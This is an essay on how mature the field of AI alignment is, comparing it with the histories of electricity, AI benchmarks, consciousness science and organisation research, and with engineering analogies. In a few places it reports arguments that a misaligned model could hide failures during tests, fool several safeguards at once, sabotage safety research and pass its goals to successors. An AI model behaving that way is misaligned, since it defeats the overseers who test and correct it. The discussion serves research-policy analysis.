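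The historian Friedrich Steinle treats Dufay's work as an example of exploratory experimentation, in which researchers vary the conditions widely in search of regularities and change their concepts if the old ones don't allow them to state any. If Steinle is right, a field can form good basic concepts before it has a theory, which counts against the view that alignment must do its conceptual work before its experiments. But one piece of copal behaves much like another, whereas alignment researchers study models that developers replace every few months, and a regularity in one model may not hold in the next. Dufay's discovery also did not unite the field, and Jean-Antoine Nollet, who had worked with him, went on to defend a quite different theory.

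Benjamin Franklin did more to produce agreement about electricity. In one of his experiments, two people stand on wax, which stops electricity from escaping into the floor. One rubs a glass tube and the other draws the charge from it. Each can then give a spark to a third person standing on the floor, but they give each other a stronger one, and afterwards neither has any charge. Franklin thought that electrical fluid had moved from the first person to the tube and then to the second person, leaving the first with a deficit and the second with an equal surplus. He explained the Leyden jar in the same way, with the inside gaining as much fluid as the outside loses. Kuhn thought this explanation of the jar was the most effective argument for Franklin's theory.

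The theory could not explain why two bodies that both lack fluid repel each other. In 1759 Franz Aepinus explained this by assuming that particles of ordinary matter repel one another, while Robert Symmer proposed that there were two fluids. John Heilbron's history, *Electricity in the 17th and 18th Centuries* (1979), continues to the period when electricians learned to measure electrical forces and agreed on how to work, though they had not yet settled how many fluids there were.

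Variety clearly contributed something to the study of electricity, because conduction, the two kinds of electricity and the Leyden jar came from people with different ideas about what mattered. The jar was also unusually good at bringing the schools together, because it was inexpensive to make, its shock was unmistakable, and no school could dismiss it as another's speciality. The nearest equivalent in alignment would be a striking behaviour that any laboratory could reproduce and that every school accepted it had to explain. We cannot tell from this history whether having fewer schools would have delayed Franklin's theory or brought it sooner.

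### How benchmarks brought agreement to artificial intelligence

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces the history of artificial intelligence (AI) up to 2021, using 45 interviews, archives and about 90,000 papers. AI began with rival schools. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wanted programs that solved problems the way people do. John McCarthy favored formal logic, and Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many limited modules working together. Frank Rosenblatt built networks of artificial neurons. The schools had no shared standards for settling their differences, because they disagreed about whether a good theory should resemble the brain, resemble the mind, be simple or be mathematically rigorous.

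Early AI researchers also lacked evidence. Computers were so weak that researchers demonstrated their ideas on toy problems, such as a simulated robot moving blocks, and success on these rarely carried over to harder problems. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), an American military agency, funded much of the work and gave leading laboratories millions of dollars with few conditions. Its programme managers often lacked the expertise to assess the research, and judged progress partly by how nervous the speakers looked at meetings.

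Funding for AI became scarce in the 1980s, after commercial systems failed to meet expectations. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager, proposed a competition in speech recognition. Each team would run its program on recordings it had never seen, and the program that transcribed the most words correctly would win the grant. All teams had to share their methods. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical model from BBN Technologies narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical model won decisively. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". Word accuracy was a crude measure that ignored meaning and grammar, but it settled the long argument over whether statistical or rule-based systems were better at recognising speech.

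Benchmarks appeared in the late 1950s, almost vanished in the 1970s and became popular in the late 1980s, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. DARPA added the authority and money to make them the norm, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) points out. Crude tests tied to grants united the field after good but optional ones had not.

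The agreement covered less than the original dispute. Nobody had shown that McCarthy was wrong about logic or that Minsky was wrong about modules. Researchers had stopped asking what intelligence was and started asking which program made fewer mistakes on a task that DARPA had chosen. Koch and Peterson say this let the field sidestep the theoretical problems it had been stuck on. It could do this because its sponsor wanted working speech recognition and had little need for a theory of the mind. A sponsor of alignment research that replaced theoretical questions with performance on a chosen task might be abandoning the question that mattered.

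Koch and Peterson mainly criticize benchmarks for eventually narrowing the field to a single approach. For about 25 years after the first contest, researchers still worked on decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks, and each was popular for a time. Data and computing power were scarce, so no family of methods could greatly outperform the others. Reviewers and theorists also valued qualities besides accuracy. Early papers, for example, often plotted how many training examples a method needed, which favored methods that learned from little data.

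In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image recognition contest with an error rate more than 10 percentage points below its rivals'. Its design was close to that of a 1989 network, but graphics cards allowed it to have 60 million adjustable parameters instead of about 10,000. Unlike the other methods, neural networks could make use of more data and computing power. Publications on neural networks rose steeply from 2013, while those on other methods stayed roughly flat, so the other methods' share of a rapidly growing field shrank. Large companies had the data and computers, and little reason to look for alternatives while bigger networks kept getting better scores. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, which presents a later form of the argument, adds that because neural networks are so hard to understand, research became harder to judge in other ways, and the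 field came to depend even more on benchmarks.

The 25-year gap shows that a field does not always have to choose between more variety and better standards. It can have a common measure and many approaches at once, at least while no approach has a large lead and researchers also get credit for strengths the measure doesn't capture. The monoculture, as Koch and Peterson call it, required benchmarks, a method that improved reliably with size, and companies able to pay for that size.

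It is also debatable whether the narrowing was a mistake. Koch and Peterson concede that the monoculture brought AI closer to its founders' dream of general intelligence than free exploration had, and the progress of language models since 2021 has strengthened that argument. The drawbacks they list include models that nobody can explain. Mechanistic interpretability exists largely to explain such models, so alignment researchers are now working on a problem that might have been milder if AI researchers had kept rewarding work on models that people could understand.

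Customers soon notice if a speech recogniser scores well but is useless in practice, and this second check protected AI from some of the faults in its benchmarks. Alignment may lack such a check, because a model that scores well on a safety benchmark could fail only in some rare or future situation, when it might be too late to correct the benchmark. Control over benchmarks may also be concentrated. In AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), an interview about a study of machine-learning datasets, Koch reports that about 12 institutions created the datasets that account for at least half of all dataset use. If a few laboratories wrote most of the tests for alignment, their view of the problem could become the field's view without anyone having argued for it.

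### Rival diagnoses of AI

People who lived through this history disagreed about what stage AI had reached. Newell (1983) wrote that AI had arguably had a single paradigm throughout its short life, "or at most two". Bundy, in *What kind of field is AI?*, complained of a "methodological malaise", partly because researchers could not agree on what kind of field it was. His colleagues variously compared AI to physics, chemical engineering, thermodynamics and psychology. Newell had founded one of the main schools, and most of the other schools shared his assumption that intelligence was the manipulation of symbols. The field could easily look more united to someone in that majority than it did to Rosenblatt. In the debate over interpretability, Sharkey and his critics likewise disagree about which group to look at.

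As late as 2011, Burfoot's *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* called AI "quite simply, a field without a paradigm". He cited the standard AI textbook as evidence. In a mature science, he argued, later chapters build on earlier ones, but a student of robotics or language processing did not particularly need this book's opening chapters on search.

Burfoot also gives a case in which shared benchmarks failed. Researchers in automatic planning had a common way of describing problems and common tests, such as delivering packages with the least time and fuel, but they made little progress in several decades. Mathematicians had proved that the general problem was intractable, and Burfoot thought that the programs that seemed to do better were probably exploiting peculiarities of the test problems. Computer chess, where a new idea counted if it helped a program win, made much more progress.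 Regular competitions began in 1970, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Both fields had clear rules for success, as Kuhn required, but planning did not meet his condition that a solution be assured, while chess yielded to steady effort. A benchmark for alignment could also set a problem with no assured solution, and researchers might take decades to find out.

Writing a year before AlexNet, Burfoot promoted a paradigm of his own. He wanted researchers to compete at compressing large collections of text, and predicted that the best results could be reused to translate and parse language far better than specialists could. Large language models, which learn by predicting text, a task closely related to compression, have since done much of what he predicted. But he expected the winners to use fewer parameters and to discover explicit regularities such as rules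 of grammar, whereas the models that succeeded have billions of parameters that nobody can read. His mixed record fits Masterman's warning that nobody can reliably classify a field while events are under way.

AI's later successes have not ended the argument. In *On the Current Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence*, Cristianini describes the move to machine learning as a paradigm shift in which a community passes on new assumptions through the success stories it chooses to tell. Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, writes that AI has become extraordinarily capable while still lacking many of the conceptual foundations of a mature discipline. They can both be right, because machine learning has exemplars that newcomers imitate but has not settled what intelligence or understanding is. Agreement on benchmarks gave AI those exemplars but did little to clarify these concepts.

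### A joint test of two theories of consciousness

Scientists who study consciousness have proposed many theories of how experience arises from activity in the brain. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* mentions a 2022 review that listed 22 theories based on the biology of the brain, and a broader count in 2024 that found more than 200. *An open-access multi-site fMRI dataset for investigating conscious visual perception* says the growing number of theories has merit but makes agreement harder to reach.

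More experiments have not reduced the number of theories of consciousness, and a 2022 study by Itay Yaron and colleagues suggests why. They built a database of 412 experiments whose papers interpreted the results in light of at least one of four leading theories. They could predict which theory an experiment would support from its methods alone. Most of the experiments were also not designed to test a critical prediction. The cause may be bias, or each school may be honestly studying the situations its theory explains best, as the early schools of optics did. In either case, evidence for every theory can accumulate indefinitely without counting against the others.

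Some of the same researchers then helped to organise an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree in advance on an experiment and on which results would count against each side. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan, and *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results. Global workspace theory, which Anthropic's researchers later borrowed for their work on language models, describes a shared space that depends especially on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the ability of a network to influence itself, and its supporters expect to find that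 network mainly at the back of the brain.

Teams with no commitment to either theory tested three predictions by recording the brain activity of 256 people with three methods, including electrodes inside the skulls of 34 epilepsy patients. Participants watched for particular targets among faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each turned in one of three directions and shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds.

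| What the researchers tested | Global workspace theory | Integrated information theory | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain holds what a person sees | The front must hold it | The back holds it best, and the front adds nothing | The front held category, but little or nothing about direction or identity |
| How an experience lasts | Bursts at the front when an image appears and disappears | Activity at the back for as long as the image lasts | Some lasting activity at the back, and no second burst at the front as predicted |
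| Which areas synchronise | Briefly, the front with areas that respond to a category | Areas at the back with one another, throughout | The agreed measure supported neither |

The missing second burst was the worst result for global workspace theory. None of the 655 electrodes at the front recorded the predicted pattern, though many responded strongly when an image appeared, so weak equipment is an unlikely explanation. At the back, 25 of 657 electrodes tracked how long the image lasted, which was enough for integrated information theory to pass the second test but suggests a sparse mechanism. The worst result for integrated information theory was the lack of lasting synchrony, though supporters could reply that only a few electrodes lay in the early visual areas where it would have to appear. Results from a different measure of connection, which the researchers had not chosen in advance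 for this test, fitted global workspace theory better.

Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and let supporters of integrated information theory and global workspace theory write separate discussions of the results. Supporters of integrated information theory claimed the first two predictions as successes but accepted that the data did not support the third. In 2023, after the first results came out but before the full report appeared, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected partly to the attention it was getting as a leading theory, so the test had helped to start a new dispute about which theories deserved testing.

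Part of the difficulty came from the study's design. Each theory has a mathematical or computational core and a further claim about where in the brain to find it. Ferrante and colleagues could test only the claim about location, and they acknowledge that theorists could respond to a failure by changing the location and keeping the core.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a theory's supporters give it a probability of 0.8. If they think that a true theory would fail the test one time in ten and a false one six times in ten, a failure should reduce their confidence to

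(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.4

If they instead think that even a true theory would fail this test half the time, because the claim about location was always a guess, the same failure reduces their confidence only to about 0.77. Two people can therefore agree on the experiment, the prediction and the result but disagree about whether the failure was serious. Ferrante and colleagues had ranked the predictions by importance beforehand, but they conclude that the field urgently needs a quantitative way to weigh such evidence.

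*Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the more important lesson is about measurement, not the theories. Several theories share some of the predictions, so a failed prediction does not single out one theory. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, have since published plans to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice, where researchers can make recordings that are rarely possible in people.

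I think the joint test was still worth doing. Kuhn's account suggests that schools without a common paradigm will fail to engage with each other's arguments, yet these two specified in advance which results would count against their theories. Most of the support for each theory had come from experiments its own supporters chose, but after the test each side had a specific failure to explain. It is less clear that the test reduces the number of theories, since neither side gave up and most of the other theories were not included.

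Alignment researchers could run such tests far more easily, because they can copy a model and repeat an experiment on it thousands of times. They could reasonably start with the dispute between Google DeepMind's interpretability team and those who seek a full understanding of networks. Before anyone trained the models, the two sides could state which tasks a faithful account of a network's internals should help with, and how much less confident they would be if it didn't help. A third group would then run the experiment. But no joint test can address the disagreement about how far today's results apply to much more capable models unless both sides first agree that some present model is an adequate stand-in.

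### Calls for consensus in organisation research

Organisation researchers, who study how companies and other organisations work, have argued openly about whether their field should seek agreement. Jeffrey Pfeffer, a professor at Stanford's business school, started the argument with *Barriers to the Advance of Organizational Science* (1993). He argued that disciplines whose members agree on theories and methods get more money and have more influence in universities. Researchers in his own discipline valued novelty and kept adding theories without discarding any. He warned that a better organised rival such as economics could take the discipline over. He also argued that agreement would come only if an influential group enforced it through its control of journals and appointments.

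John Van Maanen, an ethnographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied to Pfeffer in *Style as Theory* (1995). He thought Pfeffer's plan was authoritarian and based on a naive picture of science. He argued that theories persuade partly through how they are written, and that the field had learned a great deal from unorthodox writers whom an enforced consensus would have shut out. His main example was Karl Weick, whose essays influenced many researchers even though they did not resemble normal scientific papers.

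Nobody carried out Pfeffer's plan. Several theories from the 1970s, including one Pfeffer helped develop, are still taught side by side. One reason is probably that organisation research has never had a sponsor like DARPA. Business schools pay for much of it from teaching income, and an author rejected by one journal can try another. Alignment has a few large funders and laboratories, so somebody could impose a standard on it much more easily, whether or not that would be wise.

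Pfeffer's comparison between disciplines is also weak evidence that agreement brings success. Fields may agree because they have already succeeded, as researchers on electricity did after Franklin explained the Leyden jar. In that case, enforcing consensus would not by itself bring success. But Van Maanen's side has no clear evidence that variety has helped either. Organisation research has no accepted measure of progress, so people who disagree about the value of its variety will also disagree about what the field has achieved.

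### Criticism of Kuhn's stages

Comparing alignment with any of these fields assumes that sciences pass through similar stages, which many historians and philosophers doubt. Kuhn took most of his cases from physics, chemistry and astronomy, and he chose them to illustrate his account rather than sampling sciences to see how many fit it. Ernst Mayr, an evolutionary biologist and historian of biology, argued that biology does not fit Kuhn's account. After Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, several theories of how evolution works competed for about eighty years, and biologists did much good research during that time.

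Even physics fits Kuhn's account less neatly than his readers might expect. In *Image and Logic* (1997), the historian Peter Galison describes theorists, experimenters and instrument makers as having separate traditions, which do not all break at the same time. When theorists change their minds, detector builders may carry on much as before. This description fits alignment fairly well. Large language models transformed experimental work, but some of the older arguments about agents and goals continued with little change.

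People who work on AI safety also object that Kuhn wrote mainly about sciences that aim at discovery, whereas alignment researchers want to produce an AI system that is good for people. They may therefore agree about ends and be confused only about means, which would be a less serious problem than the early electricians had. Agreement about ends can work well. In Burfoot's account of the microprocessor industry, engineers knew that a chip was better if it computed correctly and was faster, cheaper or less power-hungry, and they made rapid progress through many failed products and bankruptcies. But anyone can check whether a chip multiplies correctly, and alignment researchers have no such check for future systems. Jha and colleagues also found that these researchers do not agree about what would make a system aligned.

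If Kuhn's stages are unreliable, we cannot infer that someone like Franklin will unify alignment just because electricity was once preparadigmatic too. We can still compare particular features of the fields, such as whether the schools can reproduce each other's results or whether one funder can set the rules, because those comparisons do not depend on Kuhn being right about the order in which sciences develop.

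### What a few histories can show

Historians also have much more reason to write about electricity than about a field that argued for fifty years without result. This can make rivalry between schools look more useful than it was. Suppose that 100 fields begin without agreed concepts, 90 with rival schools and ten with only one school each, and that a fifth of each group eventually settles on a paradigm, so rivalry makes no difference. Someone who reads the histories of the 20 successful fields will find that 18 had rival schools, and may conclude that rivalry leads to agreement. To see the mistake, the reader would need to know about the 72 fields with rival schools that never settled on a paradigm, most of which no historian has written about.

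Consciousness science and organisation research are somewhat useful comparisons because neither has agreed on its basic concepts. But this section includes them because their members wrote unusually frank accounts of their disagreements, so they do not represent unsettled fields in general. Both are also still active and well staffed. A field that lost its funding, or whose members gradually left, would better show how bad the outcome can be.

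A few cases can still refute a general claim, however they were chosen. The planning researchers had shared benchmarks and made little progress, so shared benchmarks are not always enough. Electricians learned to measure forces without agreeing on the number of electrical fluids, so a field can sometimes advance before it settles what its subject is. Neither case shows how often these things happen, which is what someone dividing a budget would most like to know.

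Besides settling on basic concepts or failing to, a field can form and then be absorbed into older disciplines. Bao, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *From Division to Unity*, traced the rise of computational social science, which uses computers to study society, through 11 million papers from 1990 to 2021. In the 1990s its papers were scattered among those of the older disciplines. Between the early 2000s and 2014 they grew more alike and formed a distinct cluster. After that the cluster faded as the methods spread back into sociology, political science and psychology. Sharing data-driven methods tended to make papers from different disciplines more similar, but in several pairs of disciplines, papers that did not use them grew further apart. Alignment could go the same way, with its experimental methods becoming a normal part of machine learning while its conceptual schools developed separately.

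It would be better to choose the fields before knowing how they turned out. For example, one could take every field that founded a journal in 1970, record how many schools of thought it had and who funded it, and then see whether it agreed on basic concepts, split, merged with another field or disappeared. This would still miss fields that never became organised enough to found a journal.

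## How to choose a comparator when parts of alignment differ in maturity

Nobody has yet followed a whole cohort of fields from the start, so anyone who wants advice for alignment now has to choose among the few fields already studied. Philosophers who study how findings carry over from one setting to another think the obvious method, choosing the field that most resembles alignment, is a mistake, and their reasons suggest a better one.

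### When a finding carries over

Smaller school classes helped pupils in Tennessee. To copy this success, California needed enough good teachers and space for the extra classes. Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie, who wrote a guide to using evidence in public policy, call such requirements helping factors. The LSE Impact of Social Sciences blog's *Evidence alone is not enough* (2012) explains that the Tennessee results don't show which helping factors smaller classes need, let alone whether another state has them. To find out, people have to think about how and why the smaller classes worked in Tennessee. Cartwright and Hardie therefore criticise the usual advice, which according to the World Bank's *I've been reading* is to expect the same result wherever the population is "sufficiently similar".

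The helping factors also depend on which mechanism is at work. In Hardie's (2012) example, if security cameras reduce crime by deterring people, it may not matter whether a court would accept the recordings as evidence. Similarly, grants should help bring newcomers into a research field if they stay away for lack of money, but money alone may do little if they stay away because they do not want to challenge a leading figure, as Azoulay and colleagues suspected in biomedicine.

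The philosopher Daniel Steel studied the same problem in biology, where researchers often test substances on animals to learn about people. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* quotes Steel's rule that a difference between two cases matters only if it changes whether the finding is true in the new case. Aflatoxins, which are poisons made by mould, cause cancer in rats, but researchers did not find this effect in mice. To find out which animal was the better guide to people, they compared how all three species break the poison down. The first phase was much the same in each. In the second phase, mice made the poison harmless very effectively, while rats and people did not, so researchers could rely on the rat regardless of which animal was more like a person in other ways.

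For research policy, Steel's rule means that a difference between alignment and another field matters only if it changes the mechanism behind the lesson. Counting similarities can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example in which microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes suggest that simple life might exist on Mars. Antarctica is more like the cold Mars of today than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, but ancient Mars is the more likely place for life because cold makes life less likely. Similarly, consciousness science could resemble alignment more than biochemistry does and still be a worse guide to a particular policy.

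The philosopher Paul Bartha proposes two conditions for a good analogy. First, the case one is learning from must show a clear connection between the features the two cases share and the feature one hopes to carry over. Second, the new case must not differ in a critical way that would break this connection. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with the same perimeter, so one might guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with the same surface area. To judge the guess, Bartha would check whether the proof for rectangles relies on anything known to have no counterpart in three dimensions. A lesson about research policy seldom comes with a proof, but it usually comes with a mechanism, which one can examine in the same way.

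### The extrapolator's circle

Learning whether a mechanism works the same way in alignment as in another field seems to require so much knowledge of alignment that the other field becomes unnecessary. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. *Models and mechanisms* therefore requires that a method of extrapolating from animals to people work with only limited information about people, and it proposes comparative process tracing. Researchers using this method compare only the stages where the two cases are most likely to differ, particularly a late stage that any effect has to pass through. If the effect reaches that stage in both cases, earlier differences cannot have blocked it.

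Similarly, a funder could look for alignment approaches that everybody stopped working on after seeing the same discouraging results. In Zollman's model, this is the last step before a community loses a good approach. The funder wouldn't need to know whether less communication would improve the research overall.

In *Extrapolation of causal effects*, Khosrowi (2019) argues that this method is much less useful for predicting the effects of a policy nobody has tried. Aflatoxin researchers already had data on people who had been exposed to the poison and developed liver cancer. Someone who plans to hand out mosquito nets in a new region has no such data, because nobody can observe whether people will hang the nets over beds or fish with them until the nets arrive. Khosrowi suggests asking people what they would do, but warns that they may be overconfident or have reasons to mislead.

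Most lessons about diversity seem never to have been tested on alignment by a funder. Funders could ask researchers which results would make them abandon their approach. The answers would be easy to collect, though researchers may overestimate how readily they would abandon it.

A policy can also change the field it is supposed to help. Steel cites a Malaysian village where an irrigation project allowed farmers to grow two rice crops a year. Incomes rose at first, but landowners then had to harvest faster, so they rented machines and stopped hiring their poorer neighbours. Similarly, if a funder rewards unusual research problems, researchers may learn to describe ordinary problems as unusual, and the funder will find it harder to tell the two apart.

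### Three questions to ask about a lesson

These ideas lead to a short test for any lesson that someone wants to apply to alignment:

1. Does the lesson's mechanism need a shared measure of success?
2. Does the effect vary with maturity in the evidence the lesson comes from?
3. Which part of alignment is the lesson for?

A shared measure of success is the helping factor that established fields are most likely to have without mentioning it. Mathematicians who use a colleague's theorem, for example, rarely add that everyone agreed the proof was correct. Someone who copies their way of working into a field without such agreement could repeat California's mistake of making classes smaller without enough teachers.

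The question about maturity asks whether it is a moderator, a feature that changes the size or direction of an effect. Khosrowi uses an equation that comes down to

effect = b + g × W

where W is the value of the moderator, b is the effect when W is zero, and g is the amount that each unit of W adds. Suppose that W is a field's maturity on a scale from 0 to 1, and that a study of fields at 0.8 finds that riskier projects raise output by 6 per cent. If b is 6 and g is 0, the policy would also add 6 per cent in a field at 0.2. But b could just as well be −4 and g 12.5, which gives the same 6 per cent at 0.8 and a loss of 1.5 per cent at 0.2. The study cannot tell these two possibilities apart, because all its fields are equally mature.

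A study of fields at several stages could estimate g, but g might still differ in alignment. In Khosrowi's example, supplementary lessons help pupils learn in one place and harm them in another, where classmates look down on those who need extra help. Maturity could likewise make risk-taking more valuable in biochemistry but not in alignment.

Choosing a comparator requires asking which part of alignment the comparison covers, because research on known failures has public scores, interpretability has them only for some technical problems, and agent foundations has no agreed test.

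### The test applied to three lessons

Limiting communication between teams requires a shared measure of success, because researchers in Zollman's model abandon an approach only if they all accept that it did badly. The model varies the difficulty of learning but not maturity, and the benefit of limiting communication disappears when each round of results is informative.

Taking more risk in choosing problems also requires researchers to agree on which objects exist and what it takes to link two of them. In the work of Rzhetsky and colleagues, taking more risk works better as a field matures, but maturity there meant only how many of the links scientists had already found.

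Protecting newcomers from a fixed canon depends less on agreement. Busy readers can miss a new paper whatever their standards are, although a funder needs some standard to judge whether the protected work was good. There is little evidence on how maturity affects this. Azoulay and colleagues found differences between more and less coherent subfields, but these could be due to chance, and all the subfields had settled concepts.

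| Lesson | Training against known failures | Interpretability | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit communication between teams | No. Trials are quick and scores are clear, so a few bad results need not end work on a good method. | Probably not. Bad results can turn many people against a tool, but those who reject the test carry on anyway. | No. The schools have no common trials that could mislead them all, and isolation would make it harder to learn from one another. |
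| Take more risk in problem choice | Later. Familiar methods still reduce most of the faults, so caution makes sense until they stop working. | Only on technical problems such as shrinkage. Elsewhere the best-studied objects may not exist, so staying close to them is not cautious. | The lesson gives no advice, because researchers have not agreed on the objects that would make a problem close or distant. |
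| Protect newcomers from a fixed canon | Protect new tests more than new methods. A new method can win on a public benchmark, but a new benchmark needs other people to adopt it. | Yes, tentatively. Attention gathered around one method, and a newcomer has no agreed score with which to prove a rival. | Only from the influence of leading figures. The field is too small for a flood of papers to be the main obstacle. |

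The entry on communication in interpretability is the least certain. If sparse autoencoders deserve another chance, decisions like Google DeepMind's to give them less priority could lead the field to abandon them too early. Even then, paying a few people to keep working on the method would preserve it without the drawbacks of secrecy.

It may be worth taking more risk sooner on some known failures than on others. On sycophancy, Anthropic's agents relied almost entirely on one type of method and made only modest progress, which could mean that the familiar approach has little more to offer. But pushing the agents to be more original did not produce a method that held up better in the Petri tests, so the evidence for switching approaches is weak.

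The entries could also change as the work changes. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked for days. If researchers had to run week-long tests on large models, each team would see few results, and advice to limit communication might then make sense even for failures with clear scores.

Interpretability could move in the other direction. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, recommends building models whose misalignment researchers can detect only by looking at their internals. Because the researchers built in the fault, they would know whether a tool had found it. That would give interpretability a measure of success, and the advice for known failures would apply to more of its work. Some doubt would remain, because a fault that researchers build into a model may be easier to find than one that develops unnoticed.

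### Steam engines, the Apollo programme and P versus NP

People in the alignment debate already use comparators, mostly to argue about how hard the problem is. The best known are on a diagram by Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, which shows a range of views on how hard it is to align AI much more capable than people. According to *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, the diagram has five labelled levels, including the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, the unsolved question in computer science of whether every problem whose answer is quick to check is also quick to solve.

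Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, uses this scale. He thinks that if researchers only have to train away faults they can easily detect, alignment is no harder than the steam engine and they can solve it. He also thinks the evidence so far does not rule out alignment being as hard as Apollo, and he is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP.

The three comparators involve very different amounts of theory. Inventors built useful steam engines long before anyone had a science of heat and work. Apollo's engineers had much to build, but they could use Newton's mechanics to predict how a spacecraft would move. Computer scientists can state P versus NP exactly, but nobody knows which ideas would settle it. Yet in all three cases people could recognise success. They could see whether a pump raised water and whether the astronauts came home, and experts can check a proposed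 proof. The scale therefore doesn't cover a field in which people disagree about what success would be.

As long as people can read a record of what a model did and see whether it misbehaved, they can correct it and try again. Hubinger's argument suggests that the difficulty lies in losing this check once models do things too complex for people to follow. He thinks researchers have not really reached that point. If he is right, the steam engine is a reasonable comparator for current work on known failures, but the Apollo program is a misleading one for the harder problem, however much effort that problem takes.

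*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* objects that we shouldn't be reassured even if alignment is at the easy end of the scale. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and later inventors corrected its faults. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes, which no earlier steam device had needed, and allegedly drove it into a wall. Engineers could learn from an accident like that, but a comparable oversight in a superhuman AI might kill everyone. The post makes a good case that this could happen but, as one commenter pointed out, gives much less reason to think it likely.

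Other commenters noticed that the scale has two meanings. "As hard as the steam engine" could mean that alignment needs the same total effort, or that its safety problems are of the same kind, which people can solve by trial and error. The first reading gives no guidance on how varied research should be. For example, *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* says that clear evidence of an Apollo-sized problem would justify much more funding, but such evidence would not show whether to fund one approach or many.

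The second meaning is more useful because it is about feedback. A commenter on Hubinger's post argued that alignment is like building bridges, where a collapse teaches engineers what to change. Hubinger replied that a misaligned model might not fail visibly. Developers will probably use each model to help design the next, and a misaligned one could sabotage the safety research and pass its goals to its successor. Both could accept that engineering's lesson about trial and error applies to alignment if failures are visible, but they disagree about whether failures will be.

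*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* compares alignment to deep learning, where nearly all progress came from experiments, hacks and intuition rather than sophisticated theory, and predicts that alignment will be similar. The comparison assumes that people can tell when a hack has worked, as they can when a network classifies more images correctly. That assumption is sound for known failures but doubtful for failures that a model might hide.

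### Alchemy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, chose a much less flattering comparator, alchemy. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Chapter 11, on how AI laboratories approach the alignment of superintelligence, is titled "An Alchemy, Not a Science" (the book's online *Resources for Chapter 11*).

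The comparison with alchemy implies that AI laboratories have techniques but lack the concepts to know what those techniques can achieve. Alchemists could distil, dissolve and purify, but without a theory of chemical elements they could not know that none of this would turn lead into gold. In Kuhn's terms, they had no good grounds for expecting a solution. They did have a measure of success, however, because assayers had known since antiquity how to distinguish gold from imitations.

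The hard part of alignment may well have a solution, but researchers have nothing like the alchemists' gold assay for testing a model more capable than they are. If so, a comparison with alchemy understates how hard it is to check a solution and may overstate how hard it is to find one.

The comparison with alchemy also relies on hindsight. We know the alchemists' project was hopeless because chemists later explained why, and nobody has yet given such an explanation for present alignment methods. The comparison also gives little guidance on how varied the field should be. One reader could conclude that alignment needs new concepts and therefore more schools, and another that it should stop producing recipes and wait for a theory.

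### Aviation and nuclear safety

Keivan Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* draws on fields in which people must show that disasters will be extremely rare. Commercial aircraft designers aim for a probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight-hour. Nuclear regulators require several layers of defence and continuous checks on the assumptions behind a safety claim.

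The aviation figure depends on knowledge that alignment researchers do not have. A tester who sees no failures in n independent trials can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. Supporting the figure for one design by testing alone would therefore take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. Aviation engineers can do better because they know which parts can fail, how they fail and how often. Navaie does not propose one in a billion as a target for alignment, and admits that the field has no comparable base rates, that its failure modes are not well defined, and that the systems keep changing.

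Layers of defence need less knowledge, but they work best when they fail independently. If two safeguards each miss one dangerous act in 100 and their failures are independent, both will miss one in 10,000. If a model that fools one safeguard always fools the other, the rate stays at one in 100. Navaie notes that high-reliability engineers largely do not face systems that may mask unsafe behaviour during tests.

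He carries over only one principle, that the evidence for a safety claim should be stronger when the possible failure is more severe and harder to reverse. People can apply this principle without failure rates, but they have to agree roughly on how severe a failure could be and which evidence is strong. Alignment's schools disagree about both.

Navaie also compares alignment with clinical research. A drug trial cannot cover every kind of patient, but shared rules of evidence make claims about drugs easier to check and dispute. This comparison suits the parts of alignment where researchers can at least define the failure they are trying to fix. For example, if a model resists 3,000 representative attempts to plant hidden instructions, its developers can say that such attacks probably succeed less than 0.1 per cent of the time, though that estimate holds only until attackers change their methods.

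### Objections to matching fields on maturity

Critics could say that maturity is not the feature that matters most, because alignment researchers face problems that eighteenth-century electricians did not. They may have a deadline, since AI companies are building more capable systems whether or not anyone has learned to align them. Companies also keep some results secret and control access to the largest models.

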